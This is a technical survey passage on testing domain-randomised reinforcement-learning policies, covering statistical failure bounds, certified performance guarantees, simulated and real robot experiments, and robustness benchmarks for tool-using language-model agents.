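When the question is whether a policy fails at all, the designer can calculate an exact limit. Suppose the policy fails at a share $p$ of settings. The chance that it passes $N$ independently drawn settings is $(1-p)^N$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ that makes this chance equal to 5%:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/N}.$$

| Settings with no failures | 95% upper limit on the failure probability |
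|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

If a policy passes at all $N$ independently sampled held-out settings, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is close to $3/N$ for large $N$. With 59 settings, a policy that fails at more than 5% of settings has less than a 5% chance of passing at all of them. This bounds how often the test wrongly passes such a policy. It does not mean that a particular policy that passed has a 95% probability of having a failure rate of 5% or less.

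If some settings fail, the Clopper–Pearson method extends the same reasoning. One failure in 59 raises the limit from 5% to about 8%, and the designer would need 93 settings with only one failure to return it to 5%. If a return below 400 counts as a failure, policy A has one failure in ten and a limit of 39%, while B has none and a limit of 26%, so ten settings give little evidence about which policy fails more often.

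$N$ counts settings, not episodes. If a policy succeeds in 100 episodes at each of ten settings, $N$ is 10 rather than 1,000, and the limit on the share of bad settings is 26% rather than 0.3%. *CORE-RL* (2026), which certifies policies against noise in their observations and actions, draws a new starting state and new noise for every episode to keep the outcomes independent. This is harder to arrange on hardware. *Physical AI* points out that robot trials may be related because they share equipment or an operator, or follow one another without a break.

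The formula fails when the designer selects the settings by their position in the parameter space. For example, a mesh with ten evenly spaced values of each of three parameters has 1,000 settings. Neighbouring values are 11% of a parameter's range apart, so a policy could fail throughout a band covering 10% of one parameter's range and still pass every mesh setting. The formula would then give a limit of 0.3% on the failure rate, but the policy would fail on about 10% of settings drawn uniformly at random. The formula fails for cluster representatives for the same reason.

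It also fails when the designer reuses the settings, for example by retraining a policy that failed at two of the 59 until it passes all of them.

Choosing among several policies on the same settings also counts as reuse. If 20 candidates each fail at 5% of settings, independently of one another, the chance that at least one passes all 59 settings is 63%. One correction is to divide the 5% error allowance by the number of candidates. With 20 candidates, a policy must then pass 117 settings without a failure to establish the 5% limit on its failure rate. *Minimum Sufficient Communication for Independent Behaviour Tree Robot Teams* makes this kind of correction and tests its candidates on scenarios that were not used to select them.

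The designer must also fix $N$ before testing. Someone who keeps testing until 59 settings in a row pass will eventually succeed with almost any policy. *Physical AI* describes sequential tests that allow early stopping, but they use different limits.

*Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) compares a simple held-out test with two more elaborate ways of getting such guarantees. All three assume independent draws from one distribution.

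### Certified bounds from verification environments

Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024), in *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*, extend this reasoning from failures to returns and other measures of performance. They divide the sampled environments into a training set, which they use to produce the policy, and a verification set, which they use only to certify it. The designer must be able to sample from the distribution of environments but does not need to know the distribution itself.

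In the simplest case, the designer knows the policy's exact performance at each of $N$ verification settings. The guarantee is the lowest of these values. For more than a share $\varepsilon$ of all settings to fall below it, all $N$ draws must have missed the worst share $\varepsilon$ of the distribution. The chance of this is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^N$. Setting this bound equal to the permitted error $\eta$ gives $\varepsilon=1-\eta^{1/N}$, the same formula as for zero failures. With the ten returns above, the designer can be 95% confident that B earns less than 400 at no more than 26% of settings. For A, the guarantee is 60.

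In practice, the designer knows each environment only through sample episodes. Schnitzer and colleagues work with environments with a finite number of states. They count how often each action leads from one state to another and put a confidence interval around each unknown transition probability. They calculate the policy's lowest possible performance under any probabilities inside those intervals. In their experiments, each lower bound holds with a probability of at least 99.99%.

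With 300 verification environments, this guarantees only a 97% chance that all the lower bounds are valid, which is too low for an overall confidence of 99%. The theorem therefore allows for a few invalid bounds, which makes $\varepsilon$ somewhat higher.

The theorem applies to any policy chosen without using the verification set. The policy's guarantee is its lowest certified performance on that set. With confidence at least $1-\eta$, the probability that the policy performs below this guarantee in a new environment from the same distribution is at most $\varepsilon$. This bound depends on the number of verification environments and the two confidence levels, but not on how many states the environment has or how the policy was trained.

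A second theorem lets the designer ignore the $k$ worst environments, which raises both the guarantee and the risk of falling below it. In the example, ignoring A's worst environment raises its guarantee from 60 to 460 and the limit on that risk from 26% to 39%. The designer should choose $k$ before looking at the results.

Schnitzer and colleagues tested the method on six benchmarks, usually with 300 training and 300 verification environments and up to a million episodes in each. They then measured the actual risk on 1,000 new environments. The table shows the four benchmarks where higher values are better. The first three measure the probability of completing a task safely, and the last measures expected winnings.

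| Benchmark | Lowest true performance | Guarantee | Risk limit / observed risk | Risk limit / observed risk, ignoring 10 worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone flight | 0.711 | 0.710 | 2.7% / 0.3% | 7.5% / 5.7% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 0.595 | 0.590 | 2.7% / 0.4% | 7.5% / 4.6% |
| Semi-autonomous vehicle | 0.785 | 0.777 | 2.7% / 0.4% | 7.5% / 3.3% |
| Betting game | 30.78 | 30.65 | 2.7% / 0.5% | 7.5% / 2.6% |

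The guarantees are very close to the lowest true performance, so estimating performance in each environment from episodes made little difference here. The observed risks are far below the 2.7% limit. On average, a new draw has a 1 in 301 chance, or about 0.3%, of being lower than all 300 earlier ones. The limit is higher mainly because it has to hold for 99% of possible verification sets, including unlucky ones.

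A policy can have a certificate and still perform badly. On the vehicle benchmark, a policy trained by a form of robust reinforcement learning had a success probability of only 0.0002, and it received a guarantee of 0.0002 with the same 2.7% risk limit.

Estimating every transition also becomes harder in larger environments, because the method has to divide its error allowance among more intervals. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2026), in *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs*, tighten the intervals for a single environment when many transitions depend on the same few parameters. If no parameter values fit all the intervals, that is evidence that the assumed model is wrong. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the results of whole episodes instead of estimating transitions, so it can handle continuous states. In a navigation task,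 its guarantees stayed close to the observed performance as the grid grew, while those based on transition intervals became much looser.

The 2024 theorem also works with whole episodes, as long as they give a valid lower bound on performance in each environment. Suppose a robot policy succeeds in all 100 episodes that a designer runs at each of 300 independently drawn settings. For any one setting, 100 successes in 100 episodes give a lower bound of 91% on the success rate, at 99.99% confidence. The designer can then be 99% confident that at most 2.7% of settings in the distribution have a success rate below 91%.

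## What held-out tests have found

Most published experiments compare average scores, often from a handful of training runs, and few certify a policy. How much they establish therefore depends on their design.

### A pendulum balanced on a quadrotor

The simplest design trains one policy at the nominal setting and another on randomised settings, then gives both the same randomised test. Haridevan, Kang and Shan (2026) used this design in *GzDRL* for a simulated four-rotor drone (quadrotor) balancing an upright pendulum. To train the randomised policy, they scaled the mass, the inertia and two time constants for the rotors' response, each by its own random factor between 0.9 and 1.1, redrawn every ten episodes.

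| Policy | Return during training | Return over 1,000 randomised test episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed parameters | 428 ± 139 | 440 ± 176 |
| Randomised parameters | 398 ± 130 | 643 ± 232 |

The randomised policy leads by 203 points, or 46%, on the test, but anyone choosing by training returns alone would have picked the other policy. The figures after the ± are standard deviations. They are large enough that, if returns are roughly normal, the randomised policy would win about three out of four random pairings of test episodes. The average lead is much more certain, with a standard error of about 9 points given 1,000 independent episodes per policy.

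That calculation doesn't account for chance differences between training runs, and Haridevan and colleagues don't say how many runs they did for this comparison. On an easier hovering task, their returns varied by about 7% across five training seeds, so a lucky seed seems unlikely to explain a 46% lead, though returns may vary more on a harder task.

The test settings came from the same 10% range as the training settings, so this was an interpolation test. The result also does not show why the randomised policy did better. The fixed policy scored about as well on the test as it had in training, which suggests that the parameter changes did it little harm. The randomised policy may simply be better at balancing pendulums, whatever the parameters. Running both policies at the nominal setting would help to show whether the randomised policy is more robust to parameter changes or just better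 overall.

### How wide the training range should be

*Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (Hamed, Naik and colleagues, 2026) compared five levels of randomisation on 18 simulated control tasks. The policies trained either at the nominal setting or on a narrow, moderate, broad or extensive range of masses, joint damping, motor strengths, frictions and link lengths. The study used three algorithms: PPO, SAC (which reuses stored experience) and TD-MPC2 (which learns a model of the environment and plans with it).

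Every policy then ran in two tests, each with 15 fixed settings and ten episodes per setting. The nominal-centred test drew its settings from the narrow range, and the shifted test drew each parameter from bands on either side of that range. For mass, the narrow range was 0.85 to 1.15 times the nominal value, and the shifted bands were 0.70 to 0.85 and 1.15 to 1.30.

On the nominal-centred test, narrow randomisation often beat training at the nominal setting, and widening the range further could undo some of the gain. On the shifted test, the broad and extensive ranges did not consistently beat the narrower ones, even though only they contained all its settings. When the task was to spin a hinged object with a simulated finger, narrow randomisation did well with all three algorithms, although every shifted setting lay outside its training range. No algorithm consistently benefited more than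 the others.

Hamed and colleagues suggest that a wider range makes the learning problem harder and leaves less practice for any one region. The ranges they give show how thin the practice becomes. If the program draws the five parameters independently and uniformly, the shares of training settings that fall in each test region are:

| Training range | Mass, relative to nominal | Share in nominal-centred region | Share in shifted region |
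|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.85 to 1.15 | 100% | 0% |
| Moderate | 0.80 to 1.20 | 15% | 0.2% |
| Broad | 0.70 to 1.30 | 2.7% | 3.1% |
| Extensive | 0.50 to 1.80 | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The extensive range covers the whole shifted region, but only about one training episode in 500 takes place there. That is no more than with the moderate range, which covers only a small part of the region. These shares exaggerate the problem somewhat, because a policy also learns from nearby settings and some parameters hardly affect some tasks. Still, a range can include every test setting while giving the policy very little practice at any of them.

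For the transfer tests, Hamed and colleagues report only each method's best training run out of six seeds. The best of six draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.3 standard deviations above the mean, so their results show what a method can achieve on a good run rather than what a designer who trains once should expect. Some of the differences between ranges could also be noise.

*Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) found the same trade-off in a walking humanoid robot, though it tested fewer conditions. The error in following a commanded forward speed was 0.20 m/s with a middle range, 0.27 m/s with a wide one and 0.35 m/s with a narrow one. Errors in sideways speed and turning hardly depended on the range. The middle range had an advantage because the researchers had already adjusted it to balance robustness against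 accuracy. But the narrow range did worse than the wide one, so narrowing a range doesn't always improve accuracy.

Neither experiment points to a range that would suit other tasks, so a designer should compare several on the validation settings.

### Settings that need opposite actions

A single policy can fail even when it has only two settings to handle. Suppose half of the docking robots have their motor wires crossed, so a command to brake makes them accelerate. At 2 m/s and half a metre from the dock, both kinds of robot report the same position and speed. A policy without memory sends them the same command, so at least one kind crashes. More training or a better choice of range would not prevent this.

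*Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* introduces a benchmark built around conflicts between settings, including reversed and swapped motors. In the proposed method, a helper network learns to predict the next state from the most recent states and actions. It uses what it learns to generate a small set of the policy's weights, so the policy can act very differently in different settings. Each method was trained on 20 settings and tested on 20 new ones inside the training range and 20 outside it, with ten episodes per setting and ten training seeds.

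On the held-out settings, the new method scored 58.1% higher on average than ordinary domain randomisation, but only 11.5% higher than a policy that received the true parameters as an extra input. Most of domain randomisation's shortfall therefore seems to come from the policy not knowing which setting it is in. The 58.1% figure would be a poor guide to tasks where only mass and friction vary, because one compromise policy can often handle those.

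In *HypEMBER*, Botteghi, Fasel and colleagues (2026) tested policies that sometimes received the wrong parameters. The task was to calm a chaotic equation that describes, among other things, how flame fronts spread. One parameter of the equation varied, and the policies received its value. The team trained the policies on 91 evenly spaced values from −0.225 to 0.225 and tested them on random values from −0.25 to 0.25, so about a tenth of the test values lay just outside the training range.

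In one example, three of the policies had returns between −59 and −53 when they received the correct parameter value, and between −74 and −61 when the value had a standard error of 30%. Another policy, a simple polynomial, had learned to give the parameter almost no weight. Errors in the parameter hardly affected its returns, which were mediocre either way. A flat curve in a robustness test can therefore mean that the policy barely uses the parameter.

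### Training from easy settings to hard ones

A *curriculum* changes the training distribution as the policy learns, on the idea that a wide parameter range might do less harm if the policy met the harder settings later. In *Curriculum Generation under Structured Parametric Environments for Robust Navigation Policies*, Ray compared several curricula with uniform sampling. The two tasks were a car race with varying bends and obstacles, and a two-legged walker on ground with varying friction, pits and slopes. The policies received these parameters as inputs.

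Ray's own curriculum starts with the easiest settings and raises an upper bound $\psi_t$ for each parameter. It writes each training setting as

$$\psi_i=\psi_{\min}+z_i(\psi_t-\psi_{\min}),$$

where $z_i$ is a random number between 0 and 1. The program can then use the value network to calculate how the predicted return would change if the bound rose. A fall in the predicted return means that the new settings would be harder, and the program raises the bound. Otherwise it leaves the bound alone. The rule looks for harder settings but never checks whether the policy has mastered the current ones. An optional penalty discourages sudden changes in the settings.

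Each method had five training runs of a million steps. Ray picked the best checkpoint from each run using small samples of random environments, then tested it on 500 random environments from the full range. The table gives the average return, with the lowest and highest of the five runs in brackets.

| Training settings | Car race | Walker |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest setting only | 540 (306 to 645) | 90 (59 to 111) |
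| Uniform over the full range | 557 (404 to 621) | 111 (83 to 138) |
| Range widens on a fixed schedule | 617 (495 to 702) | 117 (37 to 165) |
| Ray's curriculum, with penalty | 650 (531 to 710) | 112 (64 to 144) |
| Ray's curriculum, without penalty | 448 (6 to 795) | 127 (101 to 152) |

Ray's curriculum has the highest average on both tasks, but with a different version on each. The version that scored highest on the walker scored lowest of all methods on the car race, where two of its five runs almost completely failed. A designer with a new task would not know in advance which version to use. Even the best version on each task beats uniform sampling by less than two standard errors, and the fixed schedule, which needs no value network, scores nearly as well.

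Comparing methods by specific failures gives somewhat different results from comparing them by return. On the car race, uniform sampling raised the average return by only 17 points over training on the easiest setting, but it cut collisions from 1.85 to 1.18 per episode. The fixed schedule had the fewest collisions, at 0.39 per episode, while the curriculum with the best return had 0.60.

### When training without noise works better

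In *The Indoor-Training Effect*, Bono, Madan and colleagues (2025) found cases where a policy should not train under the conditions it will face, contrary to what all these experiments assume. The name comes from tennis, where a player might learn the basic strokes faster indoors than in the wind.

They built 60 variants of three simple video games, PacMan, Pong and Breakout, small enough for a program to list every possible state. To make a noisy version of a game, they changed the probability $p(s'\mid s,a)$ of reaching each next state $s'$ to

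$$p_\delta(s'\mid s,a)=\frac{|S|\,p(s'\mid s,a)+\delta_{s'}}{|S|+\sum_{s''}\delta_{s''}},$$

where $|S|$ is the number of states and each $\delta$ is a random number with a mean of zero. With noise, the game can occasionally jump to a state that its rules would not allow. The program draws new noise before each game, so training on noisy games is a kind of domain randomisation in which every transition probability is a parameter.

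Bono and colleagues trained one group of agents on noisy games and another on the clean game, then tested both on noisy games. Each agent trained for 1,000 games, and the results were averaged over 500 agents. In many of the variants, the agents trained on the clean game scored higher, with both low and high noise and with two different learning algorithms. The same happened with more natural changes to the game. Agents trained against randomly moving ghosts did better against teleporting ghosts than agents trained against teleporting ghosts.

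The agents trained with noise must have fallen short of the best possible policy for the noisy games, probably because noise made it harder for them to learn which actions were good.

Bono and colleagues explain the results by differences in exploration. They compared agents trained with and without noise, measuring the share of state-action pairs that only one of the two groups had visited. Clean training tended to match or beat noisy training when the groups had visited mostly the same pairs. Noisy training tended to do better when they had visited different ones, presumably because agents trained in the clean game never encountered situations that mattered later.

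Bono and colleagues report positive correlations of 0.43 for PacMan and 0.26 for Pong between the difference in exploration and the clean-trained agents' lead. Taken literally, a positive sign means that this lead grows as exploration differs more, which contradicts the paper's explanation. The sign or the definition may be a mistake. Either way, the correlations are modest, so differences in exploration leave most of the variation in the lead unexplained.

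Bono and colleagues used lookup tables instead of neural networks in their main experiments, and they leave open whether the effect extends to deep reinforcement learning. In a related 2019 study with neural networks, Zhao and colleagues found that adding noise to observations or actions during training helped policies that later faced the same kind of noise. They found no clear benefit from adding noise to the environment itself, even when the test also contained environment noise.

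This effect gives designers a reason to include a policy trained without randomisation in the comparison. If that policy performs better on the randomised validation settings, the randomised training may need to run longer or start with easier settings.

### Language-model agents that use tools

Researchers have recently applied domain randomisation to language models that complete tasks by calling software tools, such as a function that looks up a bank balance. The varying conditions are typing errors, confusing tool names and server failures instead of masses and frictions. Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRobustBench*, collected 199 tasks and 22 ways of disturbing them, most of them modelled on problems that developers had reported. The disturbances fall into four groups:

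- *Noisy wording* adds typing errors to the user's request, or rephrases the request or the descriptions of tools.
- *Confusable tools* adds a wrong tool that has the same name as the right one or does something similar.
- *Misleading labels* gives tools names or descriptions that point towards the wrong choice, for instance by calling an expensive tool "budget".
- *Runtime errors* makes the first tool call fail, for example with a timeout. The model gets credit if it then makes the correct call.

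One study took an existing recipe for training a 3-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning and replaced its roughly 4,000 clean training examples with disturbed ones. The disturbed examples came only from the first three groups. Training included no runtime errors and none of the test tasks.

| Test condition | Disturbance in training? | Accuracy after clean training | Accuracy after disturbed training |
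|---|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | – | 63.8% | 64.3% |
| Noisy wording | yes | 61.8% | 63.4% |
| Confusable tools | yes | 49.5% | 49.6% |
| Misleading labels | yes | 18.8% | 31.2% |
| Runtime errors | no | 32.3% | 41.2% |

Training with disturbances did not reduce performance on clean tasks. It closed about 26% of the performance gap between clean tasks and tasks with misleading labels, and about 27% of the gap between clean tasks and tasks with runtime errors, which the model had not seen in training.

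After clean training, the model failed 808 of 1,194 tests with a runtime error. In 380 of these failures it stopped without making another call, often telling the user to try again later, and in the other 428 it made a wrong call. After disturbed training, it failed 702 of the tests, stopping without another call in about 240 and making a wrong call in about 462. This suggests that the benefit carried over because the model tried again more often after an error, and most of the extra attempts succeeded.

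The benchmark may reward persistence too much. It gives full credit for repeating a correct call after any error, even an authorisation refusal, which would probably recur in a real service. When the timeout also affected later attempts, the success rate of the model trained without disturbances fell from 47.7% to 14.6%. The models trained with disturbances would need the same test to show whether they persist through repeated failures.

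The exception is confusable tools, where accuracy did not improve even though six of the 16 kinds of disturbance in training belonged to this group. Zhou, Yuan and colleagues suspect that the 3-billion-parameter model is too small to tell such tools apart. One model with 32 billion parameters lost no accuracy in this group, which shows that the tasks are solvable, but its training also differed, so its size may not be the reason. Across the 21 models in the study, larger ones did not consistently lose less accuracy to misleading labels or runtime errors.

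Another experiment compared familiar and unfamiliar disturbances by training two models on equally large sets of examples, with misleading labels among the disturbances for only one of them. On tests with misleading labels, the model that had never seen them scored 23.0%, compared with 18.8% after clean training and 30.3% for the model that had seen them. Training on other disturbances alone therefore gave a little over a third of the improvement that came from training on misleading labels as well.

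This study trained each version of the model only once, so its confidence intervals reflect the choice of test tasks but not variation between training runs. A separate run on a half-clean mixture gave similar results for runtime errors and confusable tools and a slightly smaller improvement for misleading labels, which makes it less likely that the original results came from a lucky run.

*Learning to Act under Noise* (2026) reports that another tool-using agent improved on both noisy and clean tests after training with ambiguous instructions and unreliable tool responses. Without the controls on how the training program added noise, the agent did worse on all four reported scores than an agent trained without noise. On the first score, it got 13.25, compared with 16.0 for training without noise and 21.5 for the full method.

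### Comparing the tests

The same test can measure interpolation for one policy and extrapolation for another, because it depends on what each policy trained on.

| Experiment | New conditions inside the training range | Conditions outside the training range |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum on a quadrotor | Randomised policy | Fixed policy |
| 18 control tasks | Nominal-centred test for all randomised policies; shifted test for broad and extensive ranges | Shifted test for the narrow range and most of it for the moderate range; both tests for nominal policies |
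| Reversed and swapped motors | 20 settings | 20 settings |
| Car race and walker | All policies that trained on the full range | Policies that trained on the easiest setting |
| Noisy video games | Agents that trained with noise | Agents that trained without noise |
| Tool use | Three groups of disturbances, on new tasks | Runtime errors; misleading labels in the further experiment |

Within the training range, some randomisation usually beat none, as Packer and colleagues also found in 2018. The benefit ranged from 46% on the quadrotor to almost nothing for confusable tools, and randomisation made results worse in many of the noisy games. It seems to help most when one behaviour, such as retrying a failed call, works in many settings but the policy doesn't learn it from the nominal setting alone. It helps least when the settings need conflicting actions, or when the variation makes learning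 so hard that the policy never performs well in any setting.

Gains also carried over to conditions outside the training range, but less reliably. Of the experiments here, only the tool-use one measures this difference with equal amounts of training data, and most of the improvement in it required training on the right kind of disturbance. The finger-spinning result shows that a narrow range can sometimes be enough, but finding this out required running the shifted test.

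The main results are mostly averages, which can hide large differences at the worst settings, as they did for EPOpt on the hopper.

A weakness of most of these results is that they rest on few training runs. Ray used five per method, Hamed and colleagues reported the best run, and the tool-use models had one each. Bono and colleagues averaged over 500 agents, which was feasible because their games were tiny. Their result goes against randomisation and has by far the most training runs behind it, but it comes from the tasks least like robotics.

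## When a good held-out score does not carry over

More training runs would make these results more reliable, but most of the evidence would still come from simulators. When the held-out and training settings come from the same simulator, the test covers only new values of the simulator's existing parameters, so it gives no direct evidence about effects the simulator leaves out.

### A delay that no parameter represents

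Suppose the designer of the docking robot trains on frictions from 0.2 to 0.8 and gets the cautious policy, which starts braking a metre from the dock. The robot never crashes in a held-out test on 1,000 new frictions drawn from the same range, so the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is 0.3%.

The real robot's brakes have the quarter-second delay from an earlier example, but the simulator has no parameter for it. The robot travels half a metre during the delay, which leaves 80 centimetres to the wall. To stop in that distance, it must decelerate at 2.5 m/s², which requires a friction of about 0.25. If real frictions are spread evenly over the training range, the robot hits the wall on about 9% of floors. The 0.3% limit on the crash rate was correct for the simulated robot. Testing 10,000 frictions would lower that limit to 0.03%, but the real robot would crash just as often.

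Randomising friction still helped. The late-braking policy would reach the dock at full speed and hit the wall on every floor. The cautious policy learned to brake early because of wet floors, and the extra distance happens to cover the delay on most floors. Randomising one parameter can protect against an omitted effect when the same behaviour suits both, but the held-out score does not measure how much protection it gives.

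Timing also mattered on Peng and colleagues' real robot arm, which did much worse after training with a fixed time between actions.

### A bicycle robot that fell at once

In *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot*, Jenelten, Ishtaweera and colleagues (2026) trained policies to control a two-wheeled robot on mountain-bike trails. For one policy, they randomised friction, mass and other quantities, pushed the robot at random and added sensor noise. They trained another without any of these. They then ran 4,000 simulated robots at each of five difficulty levels, without randomisation.

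The unrandomised policy survived more runs than the randomised one at every level (88 to 97%, against 78 to 94%), though it was slightly slower. On the real machine, policies trained without randomisation produced strong vibrations and the robot fell immediately. Jenelten and colleagues do not say how many times they tried.

The simulated test was also unrandomised, so its conditions matched the failed policy's training. The comparison is therefore a warning about scores from nominal conditions. A held-out test with varied parameters and sensor noise might have exposed the vibrations, but the comparison doesn't show whether it would have. It also can't separate the benefit of varying parameters from the benefit of sensor noise.

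Randomised policies lost performance on the real machine as well. On an indoor course with a slalom, a ramp, a gap and a staircase, one policy succeeded in 99% of simulated runs and 8 of 10 real ones. If the real success rate were also 99%, two or more falls in ten runs would happen only 0.4% of the time. A motion-capture system tracked the robot's position, so errors in the robot's vision cannot explain the difference. Both falls came just after landing, when none of the robot's joints could correct a large sideways lean.

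The simulator also did not model damage. If the robot rode too slowly over the ramp, its rear wheel struck the edge of the staircase. The manoeuvre still worked in simulation, but on the real machine it burst tyres and broke rims and even carbon frames. Testing in simulation with any number of new masses and frictions would not have revealed this damage.

Jenelten and colleagues analysed 67 outdoor runs that ended in failure. In 20 of them the wheels slipped on dry gravel, although training had covered a deliberately cautious range of frictions. In 14 the robot hit obstacles too narrow to show up in the policy's map of the terrain, and in 10 the map was wrong, for instance because tall grass looked like a solid wall. The other 23 began with the robot leaving the trail. New values of mass or friction therefore could not have reproduced the causes of at least 24 failures.

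### A powertrain with different winners

*Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* compares three ways to suppress vibration in a vehicle's powertrain, which carries torque from the motor to the wheels. The first is a conventional controller designed for the nominal setting. The second is a policy trained with six physical parameters varied by up to 50% in each direction. The third is a hybrid in which a policy trained the same way adds corrections to the conventional controller's output.

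The researchers trained five versions of each learned controller and ran them on a laboratory rig without further tuning. The rig has backlash, a gap between moving parts that makes them knock together. The table gives the average tracking error, where lower is better. The manoeuvres differed between tests, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Test | Conventional | Randomised policy | Hybrid |
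|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, nominal setting | 0.589 | 0.979 | 0.796 |
| Simulation, 100 random settings | 0.646 | 0.950 | 0.700 |
| Simulation, 256 extreme combinations | 1.670 | 1.478 | 1.091 |
| Rig, 5 mm backlash | 0.263 | 0.400 | 0.234 |
| Rig, 7.5 mm backlash | 0.369 | 0.546 | 0.361 |

Neither the random nor the extreme simulated tests predicted the full ranking on the rig. There, the randomised policy's error was about 50% higher than the conventional controller's. The random tests had shown a gap of that size, but the extreme tests had ranked the randomised policy ahead. The extreme tests correctly ranked the hybrid first, though its lead on the rig was only 2% with the wider backlash.

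The researchers suspect the rig had motor friction and nonlinear springs that the simulator left out. They also think the randomisation was too wide for the policy to learn each compensation well. The experiment cannot separate these explanations. More training seeds would not have revealed the problem, because all five randomised policies did almost equally badly on the rig, with a standard deviation of 0.002 in each case.

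### Looking for omitted effects before deployment

Running the finished policy in a second simulator with a different physics engine can reveal whether it exploits a fault in the first. For example, Jenelten and colleagues noticed that their simulator enforced joint speed limits by applying artificial forces, so they switched the limits off to keep the policy from exploiting those forces. A policy that relied on those forces would probably fail in an engine that handled the limits differently.

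Vuong and colleagues made large gains by tuning a training distribution to a second simulator, which suggests that the choice of simulator can matter a lot. But two simulators can leave out the same thing. If both have motors that respond instantly, the docking robot will pass in both. When the scores differ, the designer still has to find out which simulator is closer to reality.

A designer can also program a whole type of disturbance and keep it out of training, such as a motor delay, a sloping floor or a faulty position sensor for the docking robot. *AgentRobustBench* did this with runtime errors in its tool-use experiment. Such a test gives better evidence about unexpected disturbances than testing another thousand friction values, but it covers only disturbances that somebody thought to program. The number of types is also small. Even if five types were independent draws from everything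 that could go wrong, passing all five would show only, at 95% confidence, that no more than 45% of types cause failure.

If a few policies are safe to run on the real machine, the designer can check whether the simulator ranks them in the same order. For the three powertrain controllers, the random and the extreme simulated settings each ordered two of the three pairs as the rig did. Adding a system with no feedback control, which came last everywhere, would raise this to five of six pairs, but the simulator would be no more useful for choosing between good controllers.

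With only three policies, the simulator's ranking would match the real one by chance one time in six, compared with one time in 120 for five policies. The policies should be about as good as the ones the designer wants to choose between. They should also include different styles of behaviour, because a simulator that ranks gentle policies correctly may still be wrong about fast ones that push the motors to their limits.

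### Detecting unfamiliar dynamics

Recordings from the real machine can also show that its behaviour is unlike anything in training. Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation*, look for this with an ensemble of value networks. Each network predicts the return $Q_i(s,a)$ that follows action $a$ in state $s$. The training data consist of simulated steps $D$ from familiar conditions and steps $D'$ from a wider range. Each network minimises

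$$\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[e_i^2\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{D'}\big[e^{-e_i^2/2\delta^2}\big],\qquad e_i=Q_i(s,a)-\big(r+\gamma\,Q_i(s',a')\big).$$

The error $e_i$ is the difference between a network's prediction at one step and the reward plus its discounted prediction at the next step. The first term makes the networks accurate, and therefore similar, on familiar data. The second term penalises small errors on the wider data, where networks that started from different random weights drift apart. A large variance between their predictions therefore suggests unfamiliar conditions.

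Before deploying a new policy, Danesh and colleagues run an existing safe policy on the real machine and calculate the variance on the recordings. They compare this variance with a threshold based on familiar runs. If it is too high, they widen the training range, treat the data from the previous wide range as familiar, continue training and check again.

They tried this on ANYmal, a four-legged robot, with ten real runs of a safe policy. The variance was above the threshold when training had varied the robot's mass by up to 1 kg either way, and below it when the range was 3 kg either way. They also widened the range of ground friction until the variance passed the same check. The new policy then completed every 60-second trial on concrete, carpet and coated stone, including with a 3 kg load.

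The trials support deploying the second policy, but they do not show that the first would have failed, because the main text reports no real-world trial of it. In a simulated test over three rounds of training, variance fell as returns rose. But each round also trained the policy further and on a wider range, so variance would tend to fall as returns rose even if it were a poor detector.

According to the accompanying theory, moving any parameter outside the training range changes the true values by at least a proportional amount. This claim needs further assumptions. For example, at the nominal mass, raising the docking robot's friction from 0.5 to 0.8 has no effect, because the motors limit its braking at both values.

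The method can also miss a problem if the safe policy drives slowly and brakes gently, because its recordings may look familiar even though the new policy would have trouble at full speed. It can raise false alarms too. If 5% of familiar runs exceed the threshold, a rule that requires all ten runs to pass would reject a familiar machine about 40% of the time.

The hardware test used this calculation only beforehand, but it could also run while the robot works. An alarm during operation has to come while a safe action is still available. The docking robot's delay shows up only after a brake command. By the time the quarter-second delay is obvious, the robot is 80 centimetres from the wall, and on a wet floor it needs a metre to stop. Briefly testing the brakes at the start of the corridor would reveal the delay in time.

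### Parameters that change after the policy has inferred them

A policy can also fail when a parameter that the simulator does include changes during an episode. Each sampled setting usually stays fixed for an episode, so a policy with memory can learn to test the docking robot's brakes halfway along the corridor and brake late if the floor there is dry. If there is a puddle in front of the real dock, the robot crashes, whereas the cautious policy without memory would have stopped it in time.

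Mueller, Akkari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Control Under Stationary Ambiguity*, analyse this problem. Suppose a fixed parameter $X$ has prior variance $\tau^2$, and each observation $Y_t$ equals $X$ plus independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$. After $t$ observations, the remaining variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(X\mid Y_1,\dots,Y_t)=\frac{\tau^2\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+t\tau^2},$$

which falls towards zero. More generally, uncertainty about a fixed parameter can never increase on average as observations accumulate. The policy therefore learns to act with growing confidence, and loses the robustness it had at the start. This is appropriate if the parameter really is fixed, but dangerous if it can shift.

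Their alternative, *stationary ambiguity*, requires the policy's beliefs about the current parameter, $\Pr(X_t\in\cdot\mid Y_{\le t})$, to form a stationary process. Uncertainty can rise and fall with events, but it does not shrink just because time passes. One way to approximate this is to redraw the parameter with probability $\alpha$ at each step and otherwise keep it. The simulation also starts some time before the policy has to act, so the policy begins with a history of observations. With $\alpha=0.01$ and 64 steps, about half the episodes contain no redraw. Setting $\alpha=0$ gives ordinary randomisation, while $\alpha=1$ redraws the parameter at every step, so past observations do not help predict it.

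In these finance experiments, a policy trades a stock to offset the risk of a contract whose payout depends on the stock's price. The uncertain parameter is the stock's volatility. The table gives risk scores in simulation (lower is better).

| Test | Trained with fixed volatility | Trained with occasional redraws |
|---|---|---|
| Volatility fixed in each episode | 10.31 | 10.33 |
| Volatility occasionally redrawn | 10.19 | 10.15 |
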